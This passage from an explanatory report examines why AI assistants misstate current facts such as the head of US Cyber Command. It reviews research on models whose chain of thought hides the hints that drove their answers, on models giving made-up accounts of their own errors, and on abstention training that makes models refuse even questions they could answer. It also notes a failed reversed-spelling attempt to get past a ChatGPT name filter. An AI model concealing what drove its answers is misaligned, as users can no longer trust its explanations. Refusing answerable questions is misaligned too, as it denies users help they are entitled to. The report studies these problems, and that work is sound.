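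Other evidence showed where the cause lay when ChatGPT could not output certain names. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT broke off with an error message when a conversation included the name David Mayer. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* got the same result with the names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley. Users had tried to get round the block by asking ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left, but they got the error again.

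The software developer Willison (2024) noted that the problem affected the ChatGPT apps but not OpenAI's API, the service through which other companies' programs use its models. A fault in the model should have appeared in both, so the block must have been in the software around the model. OpenAI confirmed this for one name, saying that "one of our tools mistakenly flagged this name", according to an article in the AI Incident Database. The company did not explain why the other names were blocked, but several belonged to people who had complained about false statements by ChatGPT.

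After OpenAI fixed the fault, a reporter asked ChatGPT why it had been unable to give the name. According to The New York Times' *Why Wouldn’t ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor’s Name?* (2024), ChatGPT replied that it wasn't sure what had happened, which was a fair answer, but added that it could normally mention any name not connected with something harmful or private. At the time, "Jonathan Turley" and several other names still produced the error. The model had no information about a filter that acted on its output, so it described how a chatbot would normally behave.

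### Experiments with planted hints

In most reported cases, nobody outside the company knows the real cause of the error, so outsiders can't check the model's explanation against it. Experimenters get around this by planting a cause. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a typical design. A model first answers a multiple-choice question. The researchers then ask it again with an added hint, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C", where C is chosen at random from the options the model did not pick the first time. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the model's reasoning mentions it.

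These experiments mostly examine the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. It should be a better guide to how the model reached its answer than an explanation requested afterwards, because only the chain of thought can have influenced the answer.

Even so, a model's stated reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) summarises 2023 work by Turpin and colleagues, which showed that a model can take its answer from a superficial cue in the prompt and then write a chain of thought that justifies the answer on other grounds. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) applied hint tests to newer models. They found that the models failed to mention hints that had been critical to their answers, according to *Training Language Models to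 Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025).

How often a model mentions a hint depends heavily on the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews an experiment in which Cornish and Rogers gave the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. This may be because a harmful hint conflicts with the rest of the reasoning, so the model has to address it in writing, while a helpful one fits in without comment. A high rate in one test does not show that a model reports its influences in general.

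*Lie to Me* also describes a comparison in which three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful than similar models without reasoning training. It used only one set of questions and one kind of hint, which relied on a model's tendency to agree with the user.

Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found similar behaviour with naturally worded prompts. Some models systematically favoured certain answers and wrote arguments for them that did not mention this tendency. Reasoning models did this less, but they still did it. A model with a frequency bias towards Nakasone could likewise justify naming him with accurate details of his career.

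Some researchers doubt that omitting a hint proves an explanation unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without stating the hint. It adds that searching the text for the hint can mislead, since a model may mention a hint that had no influence on its reasoning. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* cites a broader objection from Parcalabescu and Frank, who think existing tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not its internal workings.

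The objection to the word "unfaithful" is fair, since a chain of thought might describe real steps and leave out what started them. But someone who wants to know why a wrong name appeared needs to know what started those steps. If removing a sentence from the prompt changes the answer, an explanation that doesn't mention that sentence is at best incomplete.

### How a model added 36 and 59

Researchers can compare a model's explanation more directly with the computation behind it by using attribution graphs, which trace how the model's internal features influence one another. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used them to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the size of the sum. Another determined its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Combining the two results gave 95.

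When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens, which is the method taught in schools. The graph did not show these steps.

The likely reason is that Haiku learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. Its parallel method of adding formed because it helped to predict the right digits. Its training text contains no description of that method, but many explanations by people of carrying the 1. When asked to explain its addition, Haiku produces the kind of text that people write.

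This is a single example, and an attribution graph only approximates a model. Haiku's unfaithful explanation was also of a correct answer, but a model could easily give one after naming the wrong commander. Training text written after 2022 contains many statements that language models are out of date because of a training cutoff. A model that names Nakasone can repeat this explanation whether or not the cutoff caused the error, and the explanation is wrong if its training data include Rudd's appointment.

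### Evidence that models have some self-knowledge

Other experiments suggest that a model can learn to report some facts about itself. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua et al., 2024) defines introspection as access to facts about oneself that cannot be derived from training data alone. It tests for introspection by checking whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than a second model can predict it.

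The questions were simple. In one, the model had to give the second character of what it would write if asked to continue the phrase "Near the summits of Mount". If its continuation would be "Fuji", the right answer is "u". The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning first. The researchers then gave it the phrase in a separate conversation to see how it continued.

Before fine-tuning, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as a rule that always gives the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on new kinds of prompt. They also trained a second model on the same examples. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the stronger model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted its own behaviour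 better than Llama predicted it. More examples did not close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%.

In another experiment, the researchers took a GPT-4o they had already trained to predict its own behaviour, then changed that behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None of those answers were predictions. The model's predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour only 21.7% of the time, so it had not just memorised a description of how it used to behave.

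Binder and colleagues suggest that a model does this by simulation. It works out internally what it would write, then reads off its second character. A model cannot simulate a long text in one step, which would explain why the models did no better than the simple rule at predicting the main character of a story they would write or the length of their response.

Simulation would also be of little use in explaining an error, because a model can predict that it will write "Nakasone" without identifying the cause. When Binder and colleagues tested whether models could predict if a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would change an answer, the advantage of self-prediction disappeared. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%.

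Li and colleagues trained models directly on questions about what caused a model's answers, using the results of experiments on a model as training examples. In one task, the model Qwen3-8B received multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: A", and had to state whether the hint changed its answer and what it would have answered without the hint. In another, the researchers replaced some of a model's internal numbers for "Paris is the capital of" with those for "Rome is the capital of", and the model had to predict whether its completion would change, for example from France to Italy.

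| What the model had to predict about itself | The model itself, after training | A different model with the same training | The model itself, without training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: features of its own short answers | 49.4% | 36.6% | 32.6% |
| Qwen3-8B: effect of a hint | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |
| Qwen3-8B: effect of replaced internal numbers | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |

The untrained model's results are the most relevant to an ordinary user. Without this training, Qwen predicted that the hint had changed its answer only 8.6% of the time, although the researchers had chosen questions so that it did in about half of cases.

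The experiment with Paris and Rome is the closest to the Cyber Command question because it involves recalling a fact. Even after training, Qwen's predictions were fully correct in less than two-thirds of cases. The training also needs tens of thousands of examples whose answers come from experiments on the model, and the trained copy describes the model as it was before the training. Li and colleagues advise checking such explanations by other methods when the stakes are high.

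In *Emergent introspective awareness in large language models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added the pattern for a particular concept to Claude models' internal activity while they were running, and asked whether they noticed anything unusual. The models sometimes noticed the change and named the concept, but not reliably.

### The dispute over introspection

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) questions the comparison Binder and colleagues relied on. Two models differ in their training data and in the patterns they learn most easily, so one may predict itself better than the other can predict it without introspecting. The paper also notes that models needed fine-tuning before they showed strong signs of introspection, so the results may not apply to models without it.

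Binder and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection by testing pairs of models in both directions. If GPT-4o were simply better at prediction than Llama, it should have predicted both models' behaviour more accurately. But the two-way test does not rule out the possibility that each model generalises best from examples of behaviour like its own. A model might then predict itself better than another model can, without any access to its own internal states.

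A result from Li and colleagues supports this version. They trained several models to describe internal features of Llama 3.1 8B and had another model score the descriptions out of 100. The trained Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2, about the same as its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, which scored 77.0. The far larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 74.1 at best. Li and colleagues attribute the pattern to how similar the models' internal activity is. If a similar model does just as well, the advantage doesn't depend on a model having access to itself in particular. Which account is right may not matter to a company that only wants accurate explanations, but it matters for the claim that a model observes its own workings.

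Lindsey's work has drawn a series of replies, several of them cited in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026). Lederman and Mahowald (2026) argue that models' introspection is "content-agnostic", which suggests that a model can detect a change in its activity without identifying the change. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) report that models can recognise random noise in their internal activity. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel describe *Can LLMs introspect?* (2026) as a reality check on such claims.

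The ability to detect a disturbance would be of little help with the wrong commander, because the model names Nakasone by recalling a strong association in the usual way, without any disturbance. Cheang and colleagues found that errors of this type look much like correct recall inside a model, so even a model that could monitor its own activity might detect nothing unusual.

On present evidence, an assistant's explanation of its error is best treated as a hypothesis. It may suggest a cause the user hadn't considered, but evidence for that cause has to come from elsewhere.

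### The mammoth test

An informal 2025 test of ChatGPT shows how a user can look for the cause of an error without relying on the model's explanation. The tester, who mostly used GPT-4 in fresh conversations, wanted to know why ChatGPT answered "yes" when asked whether mammoths were still alive in December. The question most obviously refers to last December, and mammoths died out thousands of years ago.

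The first hypothesis was that ChatGPT takes "December" to mean any December in history. If so, it should make the same mistake with other extinct animals. The tester asked about Steller's sea cows, which died out in 1768, and about elephant birds, steppe bison and several others. ChatGPT correctly answered "no" each time, and changing the month to March made no difference.

ChatGPT still answered "yes" when it was not limited to one word, which suggests that the limit did not cause the error. It gave the odd justification that mammoths had lived in regions where December was part of their natural environment. A user who had asked for an explanation might have received a similar one, which would again have suggested the confusion about time.

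The tester then considered what people write about mammoths. A small population survived on Wrangel Island, off the coast of Siberia, for thousands of years after the rest died out. Many news articles reported that mammoths were still alive much later than scientists had thought, and some noted that the Egyptian pyramids already existed by then. If those articles caused the error, ChatGPT should not make the same error on a question that excluded the island. The tester asked whether mainland mammoths were still alive in December, and ChatGPT answered "no".

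Each of these questions changed one thing and had a predicted result, so the answers could show an explanation to be wrong. The conclusion is still tentative, because the word "mainland" may have helped for another reason, such as making the question more precise, and the tester could not count the articles in the training data. One person ran the test with a few questions, and the newer GPT-5 correctly answered nearly all of the tester's questions that had earlier been answered wrong. But the result is better evidence than the model's own remark about natural environments.

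### Finding the cause of a wrong commander

The same method can separate the possible causes of a wrong answer about US Cyber Command. The user should ask each question in a new conversation, because a model that has already named Nakasone may give dates that fit him. They should also avoid mentioning Rudd until the end.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly can reveal that its answer is a guess, but a few repetitions are not enough to show that an answer is stable. The crude model in the worked example answers "Nakasone" 82.8% of the time, so it would give that answer ten times in a row about 15% of the time, and twenty times in a row about 2%. Repetition also can't reveal a guess if the software always picks the most likely token.

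Rewording the question avoids that problem. In *Measuring LLM Self-consistency*, Jacomy and Borra (2024) asked seven models for the birth dates of 128 people, using 32 versions of the request for each person, with small changes such as "day" instead of "date" or a lower-case first letter. They reduced randomness as far as the software allowed. GPT-4, the best of the models, gave the right date in 54.4% of its answers. When all 32 versions produced the same date, that date was right 90.8% of the time. If a lower-case letter changes the date a model gives, the model probably has no firm association between the person and the right date.

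Jacomy and Borra measured agreement as the probability that two answers picked at random are the same. For the crude model this is

0.828² + 0.124² + 0.041² + 0.007² ≈ 0.70

while for random guesses among 365 birthdays it would be about 0.003. A high value argues against guessing, but Falcon-7B, one of the weaker models, gave the same date in all 32 versions for 20 people and was right about only one of them. For the Cyber Command question, old data and frequency bias could both produce a stable wrong name.

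The user can tell those two apart by asking for a list of all commanders since 2018 with their dates. A model that never learned of Rudd's appointment will leave him out. If its list ends with Haugh and it also names Haugh as the current commander, old data are enough to explain the error. If it lists Haugh as Nakasone's successor but names Nakasone when asked who heads the command now, it has the newer information and didn't use it, which points to frequency bias. A model with a cutoff before February 2024 is an exception, because Nakasone is the latest name it could have learned.

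A list without Rudd's name is harder to interpret. The model's training data may end too early, or they may mention him too rarely for the model to recall him. The user can check whether the data extend far enough by asking about other events from the spring of 2026. Finally, the user can ask which post Joshua Rudd holds, then ask the same about an invented general. If the model says that both men head Cyber Command, it is following the suggestion in the question, and its answer about Rudd is not evidence that it knows his post.

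Search can also cause the error, because a search engine can return an old page. If the wrong name appears only when search is on, the user can check the pages the assistant cites. A page from 2023 that names Nakasone would explain the answer. If the page names Rudd and the assistant still answers Nakasone, the search worked but the model used the result incorrectly.

If the answer is missing or breaks off, the user can check for a filter by asking the assistant to copy an unrelated sentence containing Rudd's name, since ChatGPT's block affected a name wherever it appeared.

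Causes can also combine. Old data may leave a model with only a few articles about Haugh, and the many about Nakasone may then outweigh them. In that case, the first two rows of the table would both partly apply.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to this cause | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old data | With search off, ask for all commanders since 2018 with their dates | The list stops at the name the model gives as the current commander, and the model also lacks other news from later months | The model may have seen a later name too rarely to recall it |
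| Frequency bias | Compare the list with the answer to the plain question in a separate conversation | The list shows that Nakasone left, but the plain question repeatedly gets his name | Writing the list first in the same conversation can correct the answer |
| Guessing | Repeat the plain question at least twenty times, then reword it | The name or the dates keep changing | Software that always picks the likeliest token can repeat a guess |
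| A filter | Ask the assistant to copy a sentence containing the missing name, then try the same model through the API | The app stops or shows an error, but the API returns the name | The model itself may decline, in which case the API will give a refusal too |
| A bad search result | Ask with search on and with search off, and open the cited pages | The wrong name appears only with search on, and a cited page contains it | Search results can change between attempts |

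## Trials of training models to admit ignorance

If a model gives a wrong name because it is guessing, different training might have led it to say "I don't know" instead. To train a model to abstain, developers need examples of questions that this particular model cannot answer. They usually find them by asking the model each question many times and comparing its answers with the correct one.

### Finding questions a model cannot answer

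In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) sampled 256 answers to each training question at a temperature of 0.6. If none was correct, they changed the reference answer to "I don't know". They then fine-tuned the model on the altered set, a method earlier researchers had named R-Tuning.

This is a rough test of knowledge. A model that picks birthdays at random has about an even chance of guessing the right date at least once in 256 attempts, and the developer would then count that birthday as known. With only a few attempts, a fact the model recalls one time in twenty will often look unknown. *REIN* (2026), which uses a similar method, therefore treats the result as an estimate that depends on the number of samples and the software's settings. Failing the test does not prove that the fact is missing from the model's parameters.

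Fine-tuning on these labels can make a model decline far too often. In Wei and colleagues' tests without supporting documents, fine-tuning cut Qwen2.5 7B's wrong answers from 61.4% of questions to 11.3%, but also cut its right answers from 22.7% to 9.8%.

Training a model to say "I don't know" can also make it decline questions on subjects outside the training set. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, one model solved 83.0% of the problems before this kind of fine-tuning. Afterwards it solved 2.4% and abstained on 91.3%. The "I don't know" answers may not be the only cause, because ordinary fine-tuning on factual questions, without such answers, also reduced the score, to 16.3%.

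### Rewards for right, wrong and declined answers

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and the developer rewards the good ones. The usual reward for factual questions has two values, one for a correct answer and one for anything else, so a guess can raise the reward but never lower it. Wei and colleagues used three values, +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. Under these rewards, answering scores higher than abstaining on average only if the model has more than a 50% chance of being right.

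The model writes a group of responses to each question, and the algorithm makes those with above-average rewards more likely. It measures this by

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose a group contains three wrong answers and one "I don't know". The average reward is −0.75 and the abstention has an advantage of 1.73, so the model becomes more likely to decline. With the two-valued reward, all four responses would earn −1 and the model would not change. If the three answers are instead correct, the average is 0.75 and the abstention has an advantage of −1.73, which can discourage the model from declining questions it usually gets right.

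Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions. They tested the models on CRAG and three other sets (Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue). The table gives averages over the four sets when the models had no documents to consult.

| Training | Llama: right | Llama: wrong | Llama: abstained | Qwen: right | Qwen: wrong | Qwen: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
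| None beyond the released model | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Fine-tuning with "I don't know" labels | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 9.8% | 11.3% | 78.9% |
| Two-valued reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Three-valued reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

For Llama, the three-valued reward removed more than half of the errors and lowered its share of right answers by about one percentage point. Qwen lost four points, nearly a fifth of its right answers. When the models had documents, Llama's errors on CRAG fell from 43.5% to 19.4% and its right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%.

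Larger models gained less. Training reduced Llama 3.3 70B's average error rate from 28.6% to 21.0%, while its share of right answers stayed at about 51%.

The results also depend on how the developer checks the answers. Wei and colleagues normally had another language model judge them. When they used a simple rule-based checker instead, the trained model abstained on about 96% of the CRAG questions and got none right. The checker may have marked correct answers wrong because of their wording, which would have made abstaining look like the best choice.

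### Training that goes too far

Even with a good checker, three fixed rewards can push a model towards always abstaining. Early in training, many groups contain only errors and abstentions, so "I don't know" earns the higher reward in them. *KARL* (Gao, Huang et al., 2026) found that a model could begin to abstain on every question before it had learned to answer more of them. Once it does, every response in a group earns the same reward, so the advantage is zero and learning stops.

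They call this the "abstention trap". *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) explains such collapses mathematically and presents the explanation as a caveat to Kalai and colleagues' proposal to penalise errors. A scoring rule that ranks finished models sensibly may still be a poor training reward.

In KARL, a correct answer earns +1 and an error earns −1. An abstention earns +1 if the group contains no correct answer, and −1 otherwise. In the first of two training stages, half of the questions use a simpler reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, which encourages the model to attempt an answer. In the second stage, every question uses the KARL reward.

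Gao and colleagues trained models on 19,200 examples from Natural Questions, then tested them on that dataset, general trivia, biomedical questions from BioASQ and multiple-choice science questions from ARC-Challenge. The table gives some of the results for Llama 3.1 8B as right / wrong / abstained.

| Training | Natural Questions | BioASQ | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 38.7 / 55.3 / 6.0% | 55.8 / 43.9 / 0.3% | 81.7 / 18.0 / 0.3% |
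| Fine-tuning with "I don't know" labels | 24.8 / 18.4 / 56.8% | 27.9 / 6.5 / 65.6% | 10.3 / 1.9 / 87.8% |
| TruthRL's rewards | 34.9 / 11.5 / 53.6% | 39.0 / 4.0 / 57.0% | 71.9 / 10.0 / 18.1% |
| KARL | 42.7 / 16.7 / 40.6% | 57.7 / 9.5 / 32.8% | 80.0 / 10.9 / 9.1% |
| Reward for right answers only | 56.3 / 43.7 / 0% | 66.0 / 34.0 / 0% | 82.4 / 17.6 / 0% |

KARL did better than TruthRL on unfamiliar subjects. On BioASQ, the model's share of right answers fell by almost 17 points with TruthRL's rewards but rose by about two with KARL's. Learning to abstain still meant fewer right answers on Natural Questions, where the same model trained for right answers alone reached 56.3%, nearly 14 points above KARL.

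Whether KARL is better overall depends on how harmful a wrong answer is, so a medical service and a quiz app could reasonably choose different methods. On Natural Questions, KARL gave 7.8 points more right answers than TruthRL's rewards but also 5.2 points more wrong ones, so it is better only if a wrong answer does less than 1.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good. For Qwen2.5 7B, the other model in the trial, that threshold was about 0.75.

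### Abstention training compared with a confidence threshold

A developer can also use separate software that scores each answer for confidence and withholds those below a threshold. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, compared this approach with training the model to abstain. They compared the two at the same answer rate, because a model can lower its error rate by answering fewer questions. They used three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of questions.

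On average, 26.9% of the answers from models trained with TruthRL's rewards were wrong, compared with 31.3% for the original models when they abstained above a threshold of semantic entropy, a measure of disagreement between repeated answers. The trained models did better because they answered more questions correctly. They were no better at choosing when to abstain. About 84% of the questions they declined were ones the original model had got wrong, and the share was similar with the threshold.

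Zhang and colleagues then trained models only for accuracy and added a confidence threshold afterwards. When they used a probe of the model's internal activity to score confidence, the average error rate was 1.5 points lower than with TruthRL. The whole gain came from one of the three models, and the method was slightly worse on the other two. Still, this shows that a developer can get similar results without teaching the model to abstain.

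A threshold is also easier to adjust than an abstention reward. Zhang and colleagues retrained models with abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, and the share of questions answered varied by less than five percentage points in eight of nine settings. The reward had more effect in other trials. In Wei and colleagues' test on CRAG, abstentions rose from 15.4% to 33.7% over the same range of rewards, and *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes the abstention reward as a direct and effective control. A developer would probably have to find the right reward for each model by trial and error.

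### Rewards for stated confidence

Instead of choosing between an answer and "I don't know", a model can give an answer and state how sure it is. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trains models to do this with the reward

*k* − (*c* − *k*)²

where *k* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *c* is the stated confidence, between 0 and 1. The squared part is the Brier score, a measure from weather forecasting. *RL-ARC* (2026) subtracts the same score from its reward for correctness.

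If a model states a confidence of 0.9, a correct answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. If such answers are right only 60% of the time, the expected reward is 0.6 × 0.99 − 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.27. Stating a confidence of 0.6 would raise it to 0.36, the highest possible at that accuracy. The best confidence to state is always the true chance *p* of being right, which gives an expected reward of *p*². The model therefore also gains by becoming more accurate. *Beyond Binary Rewards* reports that ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse and that this reward improved it.

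The reward for correctness is essential because, with the Brier score alone, a model loses nothing by declining to answer and stating zero confidence. That probably explains why, in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), a small Qwen model trained with a Brier reward abstained on 98.8% of mathematics problems, up from 3.1%.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* points out that the balance between the two parts also matters. If the Brier score counted double, an honest attempt at a question with a 10% chance of success would earn 0.1 − 2 × 0.09 = −0.08 on average, while a deliberately useless answer with zero confidence would earn 0.

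Wei and colleagues object that a perfectly calibrated model still states falsehoods if it always answers. This is true when the user sees every answer, but an app could hide answers with low stated confidence or show the user how confident the model says it is.

### Rankings and users that favour an answer

In OpenAI's 2025 comparison on SimpleQA, o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini but made nearly three times as many errors. When it answered, o4-mini was right 24% of the time, compared with 46% for the newer model. It attempted an additional 51% of the questions, which raised its share of right answers by two percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 49. Its total score would be higher than the newer model's only if the penalty for an error were less than about 0.04 of the credit for a right answer.

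The two models differed in many ways, so the comparison cannot show how much of the change came from abstention training. In OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, the earlier reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview also declined to answer more questions than GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, perhaps because reasoning helped them identify questions they could not answer. But o4-mini, also a reasoning model, almost never abstained, so reasoning alone does not make a model abstain.

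In Wei and colleagues' trial, the two-valued reward produced the most correct answers for both Llama and Qwen, so it would rank first by accuracy, even though more than 60% of the resulting answers were wrong. Human raters can add to the pressure because, according to *TIAR* (2026), training on people's preferences makes responses sound confident at the expense of factual accuracy.

### Outdated commanders and dated answers

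Abstention training helps least when a model gives a very high probability to an outdated name. At the temperature of 0.6 that Wei and colleagues used, the crude model in the worked example would give "Nakasone" a probability of about 95%. Their software also dropped unlikely options once the likelier ones covered 90% of the probability, so all 256 sampled answers would be "Nakasone".

The effect of the training would then depend on the age of the answer key. If the key dated from 2021, the training would reward "Nakasone" as correct. This is a real risk, since Natural Questions dates from 2019. If the key named Rudd, the developer would label the question "I don't know", and the model might learn to decline that question, or questions about office holders in general, including those it could answer. Teaching the model Rudd's name could harm other answers, as with any fine-tuning on new facts,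 and would not help after the next change of commander.

Elbadry and colleagues measured how uncertain models are when they give outdated names. In six open models, common measures of confidence or correctness performed close to chance at identifying facts that had changed since training, with average AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.57. A filter set at the 80th percentile of uncertainty let through 55% of outdated names, and the models were more confident in 31% of them than in a typical correct answer.

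A probe trained to recognise changed facts scored 0.89 on average. This is surprising, because a model cannot contain news from after its training cutoff. The probe may have learned which kinds of post tend to get new holders. Elbadry and colleagues argue against this explanation with a test that gave identical questions to two models with different cutoffs. The probe on the model with the earlier cutoff nearly always gave the higher score. But each model had its own probe, trained on labels that depended on that model's cutoff, so the difference could come from the probes.

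A dated answer, such as "At the end of 2025, Lieutenant General Hartman was acting commander", stays true after a change of command, and the model doesn't need to be uncertain to give one. A model could learn from the type of question when to add a date, for example when asked about a commander but not about a birthday. *How often do Answers Change?* (2026) provides 4,031 questions labelled by how often their answers change, which could be used for training.

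A model might also give a more current name if it began its answer with a date, such as "As of early 2026". Hossain and colleagues found that adding a date to the question often led a model to give a newer name that it had stored but did not give by default. They tested only dates in the question.

The cutoff date a model states may be wrong. *LLMLagBench* reports that models can state a cutoff that is too early and also make up events from long after their data end. Several models seem to have more than one partial cutoff, perhaps from different stages of training. The phrase "as of my training data" avoids naming a date, but the user can't tell whether the answer is six months or three years old. The phrase is also misleading when frequency bias, not old data, produced the name.

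Two related studies test models' caution on time-sensitive questions, but neither gives credit for an old name with an accurate date. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested models on the latest holders of recurring titles. Fine-tuned models refused 54% of the prompts and invented a name in 5%, but only 25% of their responses were current as of the training cutoff. *When Silence Is Golden* (2026) requires models to answer correctly or abstain.

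A direct test would ask who holds offices that changed hands before and after a model's cutoff, along with questions about facts that never change, such as birthdays. The model should give an "as of" date with each officeholder's name, the name should be correct for that date, and the fixed facts should have no such date. "As of April 2026, General Nakasone" would count as an error, and adding "as of" dates to birthdays would count as a failure to distinguish the two kinds of fact.

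## Trials of search and checking at the moment of answering

A developer can also change how an assistant answers questions without changing the model's parameters. The assistant can compare several of its own answers, state how confident it is, check a draft, or search the web first, which is the only one of these methods that can supply a name the model never learned.

### How a search can go wrong

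To search, a model writes a request in a set format instead of an answer. Software outside the model runs the search and adds the results to the text, which the model then continues. The model decides whether to search by predicting tokens, as it does everything else. It may skip the search if the question looks like one it can already answer, and the familiar name "US Cyber Command" could have that effect, though this is a guess. The request can also be faulty. *LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026) found that Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model, got the format wrong in 44% of samples, compared with 0.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

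Next, the model writes a query. "Commander US Cyber Command" would be enough, but a model trained mostly on older text might add "Nakasone" or "2024", which would make the search engine rank old pages higher. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives a wrong date in the query as an example of a failure before retrieval.

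The search engine then ranks the pages it finds, and an old page can come first. The best result would be U.S. Cyber Command's *Commander, USCYBERCOM*, which lists Rudd as the fifth commander. But the U.S. Air Force's *General Timothy D. Haugh* describes Haugh as the commander in the present tense and gives his term as "February 2024–present". An older biography, NSA's *Gen Timothy D. Haugh, USAF*, also uses the present tense. The U.S. Department of War's *General Timothy D. Haugh* calls him the former commander. All four pages are on official government sites, so preferring official sources would not be enough to pick the right one.

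Dates would help, but the command's page about Rudd has none. The Air Force page has one, "Current as of February 2024", in its last line. A search usually returns only a title, an address and a short extract for each page, so a model may not see that line unless it opens the page. An extract from the top of the page would name Haugh but leave out the date. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made an average of 2.9 searches and opened 1.3 pages per question, while Gemini 3 Pro made 3.4 searches and opened 0.6 pages.

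An extract from a dated news report can still mislead. A photo caption in DefenseScoop's article on Rudd's confirmation calls him the nominee, so a model that received only the caption might conclude that he did not have the job yet.

Some systems also store search results and reuse them to save money. *Decoupling Search from Reasoning* (Aboah Boateng, MacDonald and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at the delivery company DoorDash, in which stored results expire sooner for topics that change quickly. A system that kept its results from early March 2026 until April would still supply Hartman's name after Rudd had taken over.

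Finally, the model composes an answer from the results. It can rely on the wrong page, misread the right one, or fail to follow instructions about format. In one of Aboah Boateng and colleagues' test runs, 78.1% of Claude Sonnet 4's answers began with "Based on the search results", although they had prompted it to give only the answer. The extra words hardly matter to a human reader, but they can break a program that accepts only a name.

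### Accuracy with and without search

In *FreshLLMs*, Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023) wrote FreshQA, a set of questions sorted by how quickly the answers change. On 26 April 2023, they tested GPT-4 with and without results from Google. An answer got credit only if every claim in it was accurate and up to date. The last column shows what a user would have got from Google's answer box or, if there was none, from the extract of the top result.

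| Type of question | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 with search results | Google alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer usually changes within a year | 12.0% | 59.2% | 32.0% |
| Answer usually changes over several years | 4.0% | 77.6% | 46.4% |
| Answer almost never changes | 64.3% | 94.4% | 68.3% |
| Question contains a false assumption | 33.9% | 71.0% | 11.3% |

The Cyber Command question probably belongs in the second row, where search made the largest difference. Part of that difference comes from the strict scoring, which gave no credit for an outdated answer with a warning about the training cutoff. When the graders looked only at the main answer, GPT-4's overall accuracy rose from 46.4% without search to 77.8% with it. The prompt with search results also contained five worked examples of reasoning about dated evidence, so search may not account for the whole gain.

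Under strict scoring, GPT-4 answered 61.4% of questions correctly with one search result per question, 75.6% with ten and 77.6% with fifteen. The order of the results mattered less than their number. When the prompt contained only the extracts, accuracy was 74.8% with the newest results last, closest to where the answer begins, and 72.4% with the results in random order.

By 2026, newer models with search still made many errors on changing facts. Aboah Boateng and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the search tools built into their developers' services. On SimpleQA, which asks about obscure but mostly fixed facts, search raised average accuracy from 30.8% to 87.7%. On FreshQA, it raised accuracy only from 56.4% to 72.6%. The models scored higher on FreshQA without search because it includes well-known facts, but with search their error rate was more than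 twice as high as on SimpleQA. Search seems better at filling gaps in a model's knowledge than at replacing outdated facts.

Two other trials used newer models. Zhang and colleagues wrote 200 questions about news events from November and December 2025. Most of the questions require information from several articles. Hu and colleagues selected 144 questions about changing facts from three existing question sets.

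| Test | Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| News of late 2025 | DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 10.0% | 84.5% |
| News of late 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.0% | 82.0% |
| News of late 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 21.5% | 74.0% |
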